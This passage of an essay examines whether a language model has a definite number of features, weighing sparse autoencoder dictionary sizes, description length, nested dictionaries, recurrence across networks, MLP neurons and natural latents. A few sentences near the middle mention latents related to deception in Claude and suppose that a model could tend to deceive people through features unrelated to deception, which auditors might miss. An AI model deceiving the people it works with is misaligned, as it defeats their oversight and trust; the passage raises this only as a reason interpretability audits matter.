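"Neuron" and "subspace" have clear rules for counting, but the counts are uninteresting because they would be the same for any layer of 512 neurons, even an untrained one. The last two meanings are closer to what people want to know, but they lack such a rule. A network that represents the months might represent twelve properties, from "January" to "December", or a single property, "month of the year", with twelve values. The definition doesn't determine which. Joshi and colleagues also think that a network may contain structure for which people would have to invent new words. If features are tied to human concepts, each new word would increase the number of features without any change in the network.

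A clearer definition of a feature might still not produce a count. The philosopher David Wiggins observed that the Pope's crown is made of crowns, so there is no definite answer to how many crowns he has on his head. We know what a crown is and can tell one crown from another, but crowns can have crowns as parts. If a feature for mathematical text can likewise contain features for algebra and topology, we might recognise features reliably and still be unable to count them. We could count only features that contain no others, but this works only if features eventually stop splitting into smaller ones.

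### When are two latents the same feature?

Even if we agree that features are whatever latents stand for, we still have to decide when two latents stand for the same feature. Researchers compare their directions, their activations (whether they fire on the same tokens, and how strongly) or their effects on the model's predictions.

These tests can disagree. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from two networks by their activations and effects, because each network has its own activation space and directions could not be compared. To measure effects, they listed how much each latent raises or lowers the logit of every next token, then calculated the correlation between the two lists. For a pair of latents that fire on Arabic script, the activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the effects had a correlation of only 0.23.

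The most extreme pair fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Both latents predict the full stop that comes next. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, so they fire on almost exactly the same tokens, but their effects are negatively correlated.

Suppose, for example, that there are eleven possible next tokens and both latents raise the logit of the full stop by 3. Of the other ten logits, one latent raises five by 1 and lowers five by 1, and the other latent does the reverse. Both latents raise the full stop's logit three times as much as any other, yet the correlation between their effects is −0.1, because their opposite effects on the other ten tokens together outweigh their shared effect on the full stop.

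Bricken and colleagues think the small effects are interference from superposition. The model may not care about them, because other parts of the network have already made those tokens very unlikely. The researchers therefore tried a measure that counts only what happens to the token that actually comes next:

attribution = (latent's activation) × (its effect on the logit of the actual next token)

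By this measure, latents that fired together usually helped predict the same tokens. The two "pone" latents are therefore probably the same feature, and the negative correlation mostly reflects a flaw in the test. But to fix the test, the researchers had to decide which effects matter.

Every test also needs a threshold. Leask and colleagues set theirs at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, so a latent whose closest match had a similarity of 0.5 would count as new in GPT-2 but as a version of an old latent in Gemma. They used two thresholds because the similarity at which added latents stopped reducing the error differed between the models. Other thresholds are chosen for convenience. When Bricken and colleagues drew a diagram of how latents split, they connected latents with a similarity above about 0.4, partly to keep the diagram small enough to read.

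Using a similarity threshold to define "same feature" also creates a logical problem. If A is the same feature as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C, but similarity above a threshold doesn't guarantee this. For example, if three directions lie in a plane at 0°, 40° and 80°, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.77, while the outer two have a similarity of only 0.17. With a threshold of 0.7, the middle direction counts as the same feature as each of the outer two, but the outer two count as different features.

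To get a count, we need a further rule. If we group all directions connected by a chain of similar pairs, there is one feature. If we build a list by adding only directions that are not similar to any already on it, the count depends on where we start. Starting at 0° gives two features, and starting at 40° gives one. Raising the threshold to 0.8 gives three.

Combining several tests would make the comparison stricter, but we could always add another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, so we can tell them apart only with a magnet. Two latents that pass every current test could also differ in some way that nobody has thought to check. The example shows that our evidence depends on our tests, but it doesn't show that sameness is up to us, because one filing was magnetised before anyone brought a magnet. There could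 still be a definite answer to whether two latents are the same.

### The count as a function

We can get a definite number by making all these choices explicit. Choose a layer and a collection of text, and count directions in a dictionary, treating two directions as the same only if they are identical. Then let

N(ε, k) = the smallest dictionary size that keeps the average error at or below ε with an average of at most k active latents

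If any dictionary meets the standard, there is a smallest size that does, so N is a single number for each choice of ε and k. N depends on the allowed error and the allowed L0, so "How many features?" is an incomplete question until both are specified, like "How long does the journey take?" when nobody has said how we are travelling.

The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues give a rough idea of the function for an L0 of at most 44:

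| Allowed error | Smallest of their dictionaries that meets it |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1,536 |
| 2.0 | 3,072 |
| 1.5 | 12,288 |
| 1.25 | 49,152 |
| 1.0 | None |

These are upper limits on N, because the researchers trained only eight sizes and a better training method might do equally well with fewer latents.

The allowed L0 matters just as much. GPT-2 Small's activation vectors have 768 entries at this layer. If any number of latents can be active, 1,536 latents are enough to reconstruct every vector perfectly, with one positive and one negative direction for each entry and about 768 latents active at a time. If only one latent can be active, perfect reconstruction requires a separate latent for every direction in which an activation vector points, which is an astronomical number.

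The count is still objective, because the value of N for a given standard is a fact about the network and the text, and researchers can get it wrong. The measured length of a coastline also depends on a standard, the length of the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the small bays. But Norway's coast is longer than Belgium's with any sensible ruler. In the same way, if we measure two networks' errors on a common scale, one might need a larger dictionary than the other at every level of error and L0. It would then be reasonable to say that it has more features, even if neither has a particular number of them. If it needed a larger dictionary at some levels and a smaller one at others, neither network would have more features overall.

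The function has two weaknesses as an account of features. It gives a number without identifying the features, since several quite different dictionaries could share the smallest size. It also measures how many directions a good reconstruction needs, and these may not be the directions the network uses. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 latents is perfectly accurate, but it only lists the vector's entries with their signs.

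### Choosing the size to suit the task

Based on their experiments, Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size "subjective" and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever works best for the task.

Their own tests suggest that the best size varies. In one, they tried to predict a known property of a text, such as its language or whether a product review was positive, from the activity of a single latent. Accuracy had no consistent relationship with dictionary size across eight datasets. In another, they switched off the latents most relevant to one category and checked whether a classifier for that category got worse while classifiers for other categories did not. Scores on this test tended to fall as the dictionary grew, though not steadily. This may be because a larger dictionary spreads a category over more latents, and the researchers switched off at most 50.

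Someone who gives this advice can still believe that there is a correct number of features. A biologist chooses a microscope's magnification to suit the task, and there is still a fact about how many cells are on the slide. The number of hills in a county, by contrast, depends on how high a hill has to be, and no survey could discover the right minimum. The advice makes sense whether features are like cells or like hills. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

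Bricken and colleagues argued that if a small dictionary coarsely summarizes the true features, an SAE of the wrong size is still useful. Even someone who believes in true features might therefore not worry about how many there are. On this view, researchers can do their current work without knowing the correct number, if there is one.

Thomasson's view would support a stronger conclusion. She thinks that when the rules for a word don't settle a case, we can make them more precise, as lawmakers do when they decide that a person stops being a "child" at eighteen. We can debate which rule is most useful, but we can't discover which is true. If "feature" is like "child" in this respect, then there is no right dictionary size to find, and we can only choose one that suits the task. But we can't tell from the word alone whether "feature" is like this. People once used "gold" for anything that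 looked like gold, until chemists found a real division that gave the word a precise meaning.

The pragmatic approach also has a practical limit. Joshi and colleagues warn that a method can succeed on the cases researchers tested and fail when conditions change. A dictionary size that works best on one dataset may not work best on the next, and to guarantee that it will, a researcher needs some account of why it worked on the first.

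### Claims that presuppose a total

The lack of a definite number matters most for claims about completeness. "We have found most of the model's features" makes sense only if there is a total to compare the found features with.

Templeton and colleagues investigated completeness in 2024 by looking for latents that matched members of familiar categories. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model then described what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any description singled out the right concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" would be too broad to match Feynman, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would make it just specific enough. The researchers had to make their own rule for what counts as a Feynman feature.

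Claude could list all the London boroughs, but even the dictionary of 34 million had latents for only about 60% of them. The researchers took this to suggest that the model "contains many more features than we have found". The 60% figure is well defined because London has a definite number of boroughs, but the conclusion about features is less secure. The researchers noted that a model could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". If Claude similarly represents some boroughs by combining more general features, it may have no separate features for those boroughs that the SAE could have missed.

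They also found that common concepts were more likely to have their own latents. A dictionary had about an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a dictionary needs roughly a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. This useful prediction doesn't depend on how many features there are in total.

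More recent work tends to report how well an SAE preserves the model's predictions. Of the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained, for example, the smallest, with 768 latents, recovered 91.5% of the model's performance, and the largest recovered 98.0%. These percentages can't be shares of the features found. If they were, and each latent were one feature, the smallest dictionary would imply a total of about 840 features and the largest about 100,000, for the same layer of the same network.

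The percentages also depend on what we count as 0%. If we define it as the model's performance when the activation vectors are replaced with their average instead of zero, the smallest dictionary's score drops from 91.5% to 87.6%, and the largest dictionary's score drops from 98.0% to 97.0%.

We can restate several common claims so that they no longer need a total:

| Claim | Version without a total |
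|---|---|
| We found most of the features. | On this text, the SAE recovers 98% of the model's performance. |
| The model has many more features than we found. | The model knows about concepts that have no latent of their own, and larger dictionaries have latents for more of them. |
| This model has more features than that one. | It needs a larger dictionary at every level of error and L0. |
| We found 60% of the features for London boroughs. | 60% of the boroughs have a latent that meets our rule for a match. |

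The restated claims are often weaker. An SAE could recover 98% of a model's performance and still miss something rare but important, because rare tokens have little effect on an average.

Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception in Claude, and someone assessing the model's safety might want to know whether there are others. The claim "We have found every feature related to deception" needs a rule for what counts as such a feature, even though it doesn't mention a number. Without one, a researcher can report only that, after removing certain latents, particular tests on particular prompts no longer detected deception. This is a poor substitute for the original claim, because the model might still represent deception in some other way that the tests would miss.

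## Proposals for singling out one correct number

A realist about features needs some fact that makes one count correct, however useful the others are. Sider similarly thinks the world's structure makes one meaning of "there is" better than the rest. Researchers have suggested several candidates for such a fact. A successful proposal must give a number that doesn't depend on another setting the researcher chooses, and that number must be a count of something in the network, not only in the text or the SAE.

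### The shortest description

Statisticians often prefer the model that lets them describe their data in the fewest bits. This is the minimum description length principle. To apply it to a network, imagine sending its activation vectors to a friend. We send the dictionary once, then the scores of the active latents for each token, and finally corrections for the errors:

total bits = bits for the dictionary + bits for the scores + bits for the errors

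A larger dictionary leaves smaller errors to correct, but each score needs a longer label to show which latent it belongs to. If the total description length is lowest at some dictionary size, that size is a candidate for the number of features.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replaced the last term with a limit. They considered only SAEs with an error below a chosen tolerance, and looked for the shortest description among those. They also ignored the cost of the dictionary, because with enough text it becomes negligible. If each score takes B bits and the dictionary has m latents, the bits needed per token are at most about

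L0 × (B + log₂ m)

For a GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 latents with an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per score, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also considered a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and gave its description length as 13,993 bits. That figure seems to be a mistake. The formula adds 7 bits to the label's 1,999, which gives 2,006, but the published figure is the product of the two numbers. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and it leaves 7% of the variance unexplained while the other two descriptions lose nothing.

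The researchers then trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and wide SAEs with few active latents learned nearly whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that occur in several digits. This is a sensible answer, since people write digits in strokes. But these SAEs described the images themselves, so the result doesn't show that the method finds the units a network uses.

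The principle also implies that a combination of features should get its own latent only if this shortens the description. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or three latents, for "A alone", "B alone" and "A with B". Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that three latents always give a lower L0 but not always a shorter description. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens, and recording which latents are active takes 0.94 bits per token with two latents and 0.95 with three. If they occur together on 5% of tokens, two latents still take 0.94 bits, but three take 0.86.

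This is better than a rule that always favours the combination. However, exactly the same network could have "blue square" as a feature or not, depending on how often blue squares turned up in the text the researcher happened to use.

The amount of text matters too, as a rough calculation with Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 dictionaries shows. Assume 7 bits for each score and 8 bits for each of the 768 entries in a latent's direction. Assume also that the errors follow a bell curve of equal width in every entry, so that lowering the squared error from E₁ to E₂ saves 384 × log₂(E₁/E₂) bits per token. The dictionary with the lowest total is then:

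| Tokens of text | Dictionary with the shortest total description |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 768 latents |
| 5 million | 24,576 latents |
| 10 million or more | 49,152 latents |

With little text, a large dictionary adds more to the total description length than it saves. The best dictionary size stabilizes as the amount of text grows, which is encouraging for a realist. But all eight dictionaries have an L0 of about 35 to 44. L0 depends on the training penalty, and an SAE with many more active latents might do better.

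In 2023, Bricken and colleagues hoped to choose between SAEs by finding the one that minimised the total information, but the total didn't generally track how interpretable the latents were. SAEs with hundreds of active latents and a low error could have a lower total than sparser ones. They went back to inspecting latents by hand and checking measures such as the reconstruction error and the number of live latents.

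The pen strokes count as evidence for the method only because they make sense to us. A realist who dismisses a mismatch between description length and interpretability, on the grounds that features don't have to be easy for people to understand, therefore can't cite the pen strokes as evidence. Ayonrinde and colleagues look for short descriptions, but they also require that we can understand each latent without knowing which others are active. They don't guarantee that an SAE's latents are the "true" factors behind the data.

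In earlier experiments on artificial data, Anthropic researchers had found that a measure of information changed direction, or "bounced", at the dictionary size that matched the true number of features. Ayonrinde and colleagues saw a similar bounce with the handwritten digits, which is encouraging. But nobody knows the true number of features for the digits, so researchers can confirm that the bounce marks the right size only on the artificial data.

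### Nested dictionaries

Descriptions can be shorter when one feature implies another. Every bird is an animal, so we need to say whether something is a bird only if we have already said it is an animal. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that using latents for "animal" and "bird" in this way always takes fewer bits than using separate latents for "bird" and "other animal". Both dictionaries have two latents, but only the first has a latent for animals in general.

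Ordinary SAE training favours the separate latents, because they lower L0. To keep the general ones, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues developed a different design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, keeps its latents in a fixed order. It has to reconstruct each activation vector several times, first with a small group of latents at the start of the list, then with a larger group that includes the small one, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

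‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_full‖²

This discourages absorption. In the earlier example, the activation vector for "short" is g + s, the sum of the directions for "starts with S" and "short". Suppose the general latent is in the small group and the specific one is only in the full dictionary. The small group's squared error on "short" is 1 if the general latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, since the group then reconstructs nothing. With λ = 0.1, not firing reduces the L1 penalty by at most 0.1, so training should keep the general latent active.

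On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption than in ordinary SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues found the same trade-off in *SAEBench*, and the advantage grew with dictionary size.

The researcher still sets the size of a Matryoshka SAE by deciding how many groups there are and how large to make them. Small groups also distort the general latents. Suppose a group has room for only one latent, feature A is always present, and feature B accompanies it half the time. The single direction with the lowest error is a mixture with about 0.6 of B for every 1 of A, rather than A alone. Chanin and colleagues later called this effect "hedging". So the sizes of the groups affect what the general latents represent, as well as how many there are.

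A Matryoshka SAE could have latents for punctuation, commas and full stops, and it isn't obvious whether to count three features or two. We can count a category together with its members, just as we could count a pack and its 52 cards as 53 things. But a realist will want to know whether the network treats punctuation as a category. If one later computation responds to all punctuation and others respond to particular marks, there is a good case for counting all three. If everything later in the network responds only to particular marks, the general latent is a summary made by the SAE. We can't determine which is the case from the dictionary alone.

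### Recurrence

Bricken and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.72 between latents from two separately trained networks. This is some evidence that latents are not just inventions of the SAE, because if they were, there would be little reason to expect similar ones from another network. They also found latents that resembled those other researchers had discovered in different models, including latents for German text, French text and prime factors. They took no side on whether networks really consist of features, but thought this recurrence suggests that features have "some existence beyond individual models".

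The weak point of this argument is that the networks had learned from the same text. Arabic script is a pattern in the text, and an SAE might pick it up from any network that preserves enough of its input. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect evidence that this kind of mistake is common. Their title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses of the time produced false signs of brain activity related to social emotions because they didn't correct for the large number of comparisons. Similarly, SAEs and other interpretability tools can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

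This objection is weaker against recurrence than against clear descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues tested a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents still had good descriptions but rarely recurred. But they varied only the SAE's seed. A similar test with several random networks would show how much of the agreement between separate networks comes from the text.

Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and comparing it with explicit alternatives. They also ask whether common questions in interpretability are identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. The number of sides on a hidden die is identifiable from its rolls, but the number of arcs in a circle isn't identifiable from points on it, because every division into arcs fits the same points. If features are like arcs, more data and better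 SAEs will never reveal how many there are.

The best recent argument that features are identifiable comes from Peng and colleagues, who assume that a network has M indivisible features, or "atoms". They prove that under certain conditions a dictionary with fewer than M entries approximately recovers some of the atoms, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They illustrate the reasoning with a game in which someone invents a small vocabulary for describing daily life. Even if trees usually stand beside sidewalks, the words "tree" and "sidewalk" are better than "sidewalktree", because a speaker who had "sidewalktree" would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

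On this theory, dictionary size determines how far down the list of atoms we get, and the count keeps rising because the list is long. Two SAEs of the same size should then find almost the same latents. But the two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of theirs. So either training fails to find the best dictionary, or real activation vectors don't meet the theorem's conditions. The first is a serious possibility, because Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs learned different latents from artificial data that did contain a definite set of features.

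We could also count only the latents that recur. At Gerasimov and colleagues' threshold of 95%, dictionaries of 16,384 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 contain about 8,600 recurring latents with TopK SAEs, 10,200 with JumpReLU and 13,300 with ReLU and the L1 penalty. This excludes some artifacts of the SAE, but the count still depends on the type of SAE and the threshold.

### What later computation uses

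Perhaps we should count only the features that the rest of the network uses. Bricken and colleagues had this in mind when they chose a fairly weak method for finding features. A more powerful method might recover features from the activation vectors that the network itself could never read, because working out the relevant combinations of directions would take far more computation than the network has available. An SAE's encoder is simple enough to avoid most of this risk, and Shi and colleagues also describe it as meant to resemble operations available to the model. However, the network may not use every feature that it could read.

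Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by changing an activation vector along it and seeing what happens later in the network. A change in almost any direction has some small effect, so they must decide how large an effect must be to count as use. They must also decide what to count when one direction has several effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) describes a steering vector (a vector added to a model's activation vectors to change its behaviour) that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one.

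Hewitt's vector is one feature if we count each direction that has a causal role, and four if we count each causal role. Hewitt trained the vector to behave like this, so his result doesn't show that networks normally use one direction for four purposes. It does show that later layers can treat a stronger signal as a different signal, not just as more of the same one.

A more basic objection is that causal tests can rule out latents that make no difference to the network, but can't settle whether to count its working parts or what those parts represent. A feature is a property that the network represents, and one property may involve many parts. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Counting the parts gives roughly 100, while counting the properties might give only one, the grammatical number of the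 subject. One part might also carry several properties, which later layers separate using information from other parts.

### One job per neuron

Neurons appeal to a realist because they are parts of the network itself. There is a definite number of them, and nobody has to train an SAE to find them. The relevant neurons are in the MLP blocks of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each layer contains an MLP block, whose neurons read from and add to the residual stream, a vector that passes through all the layers.

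Several studies in late 2026 found neurons much easier to understand than Bricken and colleagues had suggested when they objected that neurons respond to unrelated things. Each neuron has two "poles", because its activation can be positive or negative. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are still unexplained.

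Cammarata argues that researchers misread the most famous evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons for later use. A re-examination found no later neuron that read that combination, so by the test of causal use there was no hidden car feature to count.

Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by up to a factor of 300. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds. This resembles feature splitting, but here the difference is a physical one between the networks, which remains whoever studies them and whatever tool they use. If neurons are the right units, the count does not depend on a choice the researcher makes after training.

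However, one main job per neuron wouldn't give us one feature per neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never occur together. We can count that as one job with offshoots or as three jobs. He acknowledges that his percentages depend on what we count as "one thing" and on how much attention we pay to weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to related people and to MAGA hats. He doesn't think the exact figure matters much. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand the network, but we need the exact figure if the aim is to count its features.

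In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem by tracing which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons they studied in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. Given descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy. But some neurons had several unrelated roles, and grouping patterns into modes requires a rule for when two patterns are similar enough, just as comparing latents does.

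The choice of rule can change the answer even for one well-understood neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both in text about the author of the fourth Gospel and in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. It has two unrelated jobs if we go by its inputs, but only one, adding "John", if we go by its output.

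Neurons do very well on the output test. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they explain that a neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so context changes only the size and sign of what it adds. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes neurons easier to compare but harder to count as features. If neurons in ten layers all add "John", we could count ten features or one.

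Facts raise the opposite problem. To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, most of which stood for concepts related to the fact. The network represents the fact, but no single neuron corresponds to it. We would have to either leave facts off the list of features or accept that some features aren't neurons.

Researchers also disagree about where in a network there are enough neurons for all the features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that networks pack more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions, but don't do the same in the MLP neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. One of her reasons is that a method for decomposing a network's weights, rather than its activity, found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If she is right,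 the MLP blocks and the residual stream need separate counts, because the number of neurons is too high for the MLP blocks and the number of dimensions is too low for the residual stream.

A more modest proposal is to count the neurons a network needs. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of their model they examined, and the model's loss on text rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss for 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models.

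These counts are informative because they let us compare networks by a common standard, as the function N(ε, k) does for dictionaries. Like that function, they depend on the standard chosen. An allowance smaller than 2.9% would raise the counts, and changing the rule for choosing neurons can too. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, inneratom-ai kept about 18% of the active neurons using their rule, which takes the strongest in each layer, and 12% when ranking all the neurons together. The number of neurons needed on each token is also closer to L0 than to the total number of features.

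### Does explanatory success show that features are real?

Philosophers often defend realism about things like electrons by arguing that our theories would not work so well if those things did not exist. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi use a related argument to claim that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen can't simply have memorised the answers, so it must have learned regularities, and its internal structure must encode them. On this view, there is a fact about how faithfully an explanation describes that structure, so an explanation can be accurate as well as useful.

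This is a good reason to think there is something in the network to discover, but a weaker reason to think it comes in a definite number of pieces. Four directions and eight directions describe a circle equally well, and we could explain the network equally successfully with either set. That success supports what the two descriptions share, which is the circle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept this, because an explanation can be faithful without being the only faithful one.

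Lewis Smith raises a different doubt in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepts that networks represent many properties as directions, but questions the stronger claim that such features account for everything a network does. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who heard a programmer say that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This tendency came from how the program's parts worked together, and none of them stated it as a rule. A language model could have similar tendencies, and an SAE would find no latent for them because there is nothing for the latent to match.

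A realist can answer that the program still had a definite set of parts, and that the habit follows from them. Smith's argument is therefore compatible with there being a correct number of features, but it makes that number less useful. Someone who had listed every feature in a model might still not know that the model tended to deceive people, if that tendency arose from many features that had nothing to do with deception.

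### Natural latents

If observers with very different ways of thinking were bound to arrive at the same concepts, those concepts would have a good claim to be objective. John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee this in *Natural Latents* (2025). In their work a "latent" is a hidden variable that helps explain some data, and not an entry in an SAE's dictionary. Suppose the data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

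- **Mediation.** Once we know the variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

For example, the bias of a bent coin mediates between two long series of its tosses, because once we know the bias, we can learn nothing more about one series from the other. The bias is also redundant, at least approximately, because we can estimate it from either series alone.

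The main theorem has a short proof when the conditions hold exactly. Let Λ be a variable that meets the redundancy condition, and let M be any variable that meets the mediation condition. We can work out Λ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so if any uncertainty about Λ remained once we knew M, X₁ and X₂ would share it. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so M must determine Λ. Therefore, if two observers make the same predictions about the data and each has a natural latent, each latent determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

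A sceptic can object that someone still has to divide the data into X₁ and X₂. A different division may have a different natural latent or none at all, so observers who divide the world differently may end up with different concepts. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that some divisions, such as different regions of space or different occasions, are available to almost any observer. That is plausible for coins and temperatures, but it is less clear what the corresponding division would be inside a network, where we could split the data by neuron, token or layer.

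Even if we agree on the division, natural latents don't give a count. If two photographs show the same coloured shape and have nothing else in common, their natural latent includes both the colour and the shape. With three possible colours and three possible shapes, we can treat this latent as one variable with nine values, such as "blue square", or as two variables with three values each. The theorem guarantees only that each observer's variable determines the other's, and these two descriptions do determine each other. So two observers could agree about what the photographs have in common and still disagree about whether it is one thing or two.

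### Do the proposals agree?

The proposals are easiest to compare on GPT-2, because researchers have studied it often. The counts below are for a single layer, and the description lengths come from the rough calculation above.

| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Latents in the shortest description of 1 million tokens | 768 |
| Latents in the shortest description of unlimited text | 49,152 |
| Latents that recur in 95% of SAEs, from dictionaries of 16,384 | 8,600 to 13,300, depending on the SAE |
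| MLP neurons | 3,072 |

Nobody has published a comparable number for causal use, and a Matryoshka SAE would give a separate number for each of its groups.

Scientists have settled a question of this kind before. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. Some relied on the jittering of tiny grains in water and others on the blue of the sky, yet they gave nearly the same number. That agreement helped persuade the remaining sceptics that molecules were real and not just a convenient way of talking about chemistry.

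The numbers for GPT-2 differ by a factor of 64. Comparing them isn't a fair test, because neurons and residual-stream directions are different things and some of the methods are crude. But a realist about the number of features would need agreement like Perrin's, and the proposals don't yet come close to it.

These proposals agree better about which latents matter than about how many there are. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the latents that rarely recurred also had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, so latents that pass the test of recurrence tend to do well on causal use too. This is evidence that some particular features are real, and we can accept it without believing that there is a correct total.
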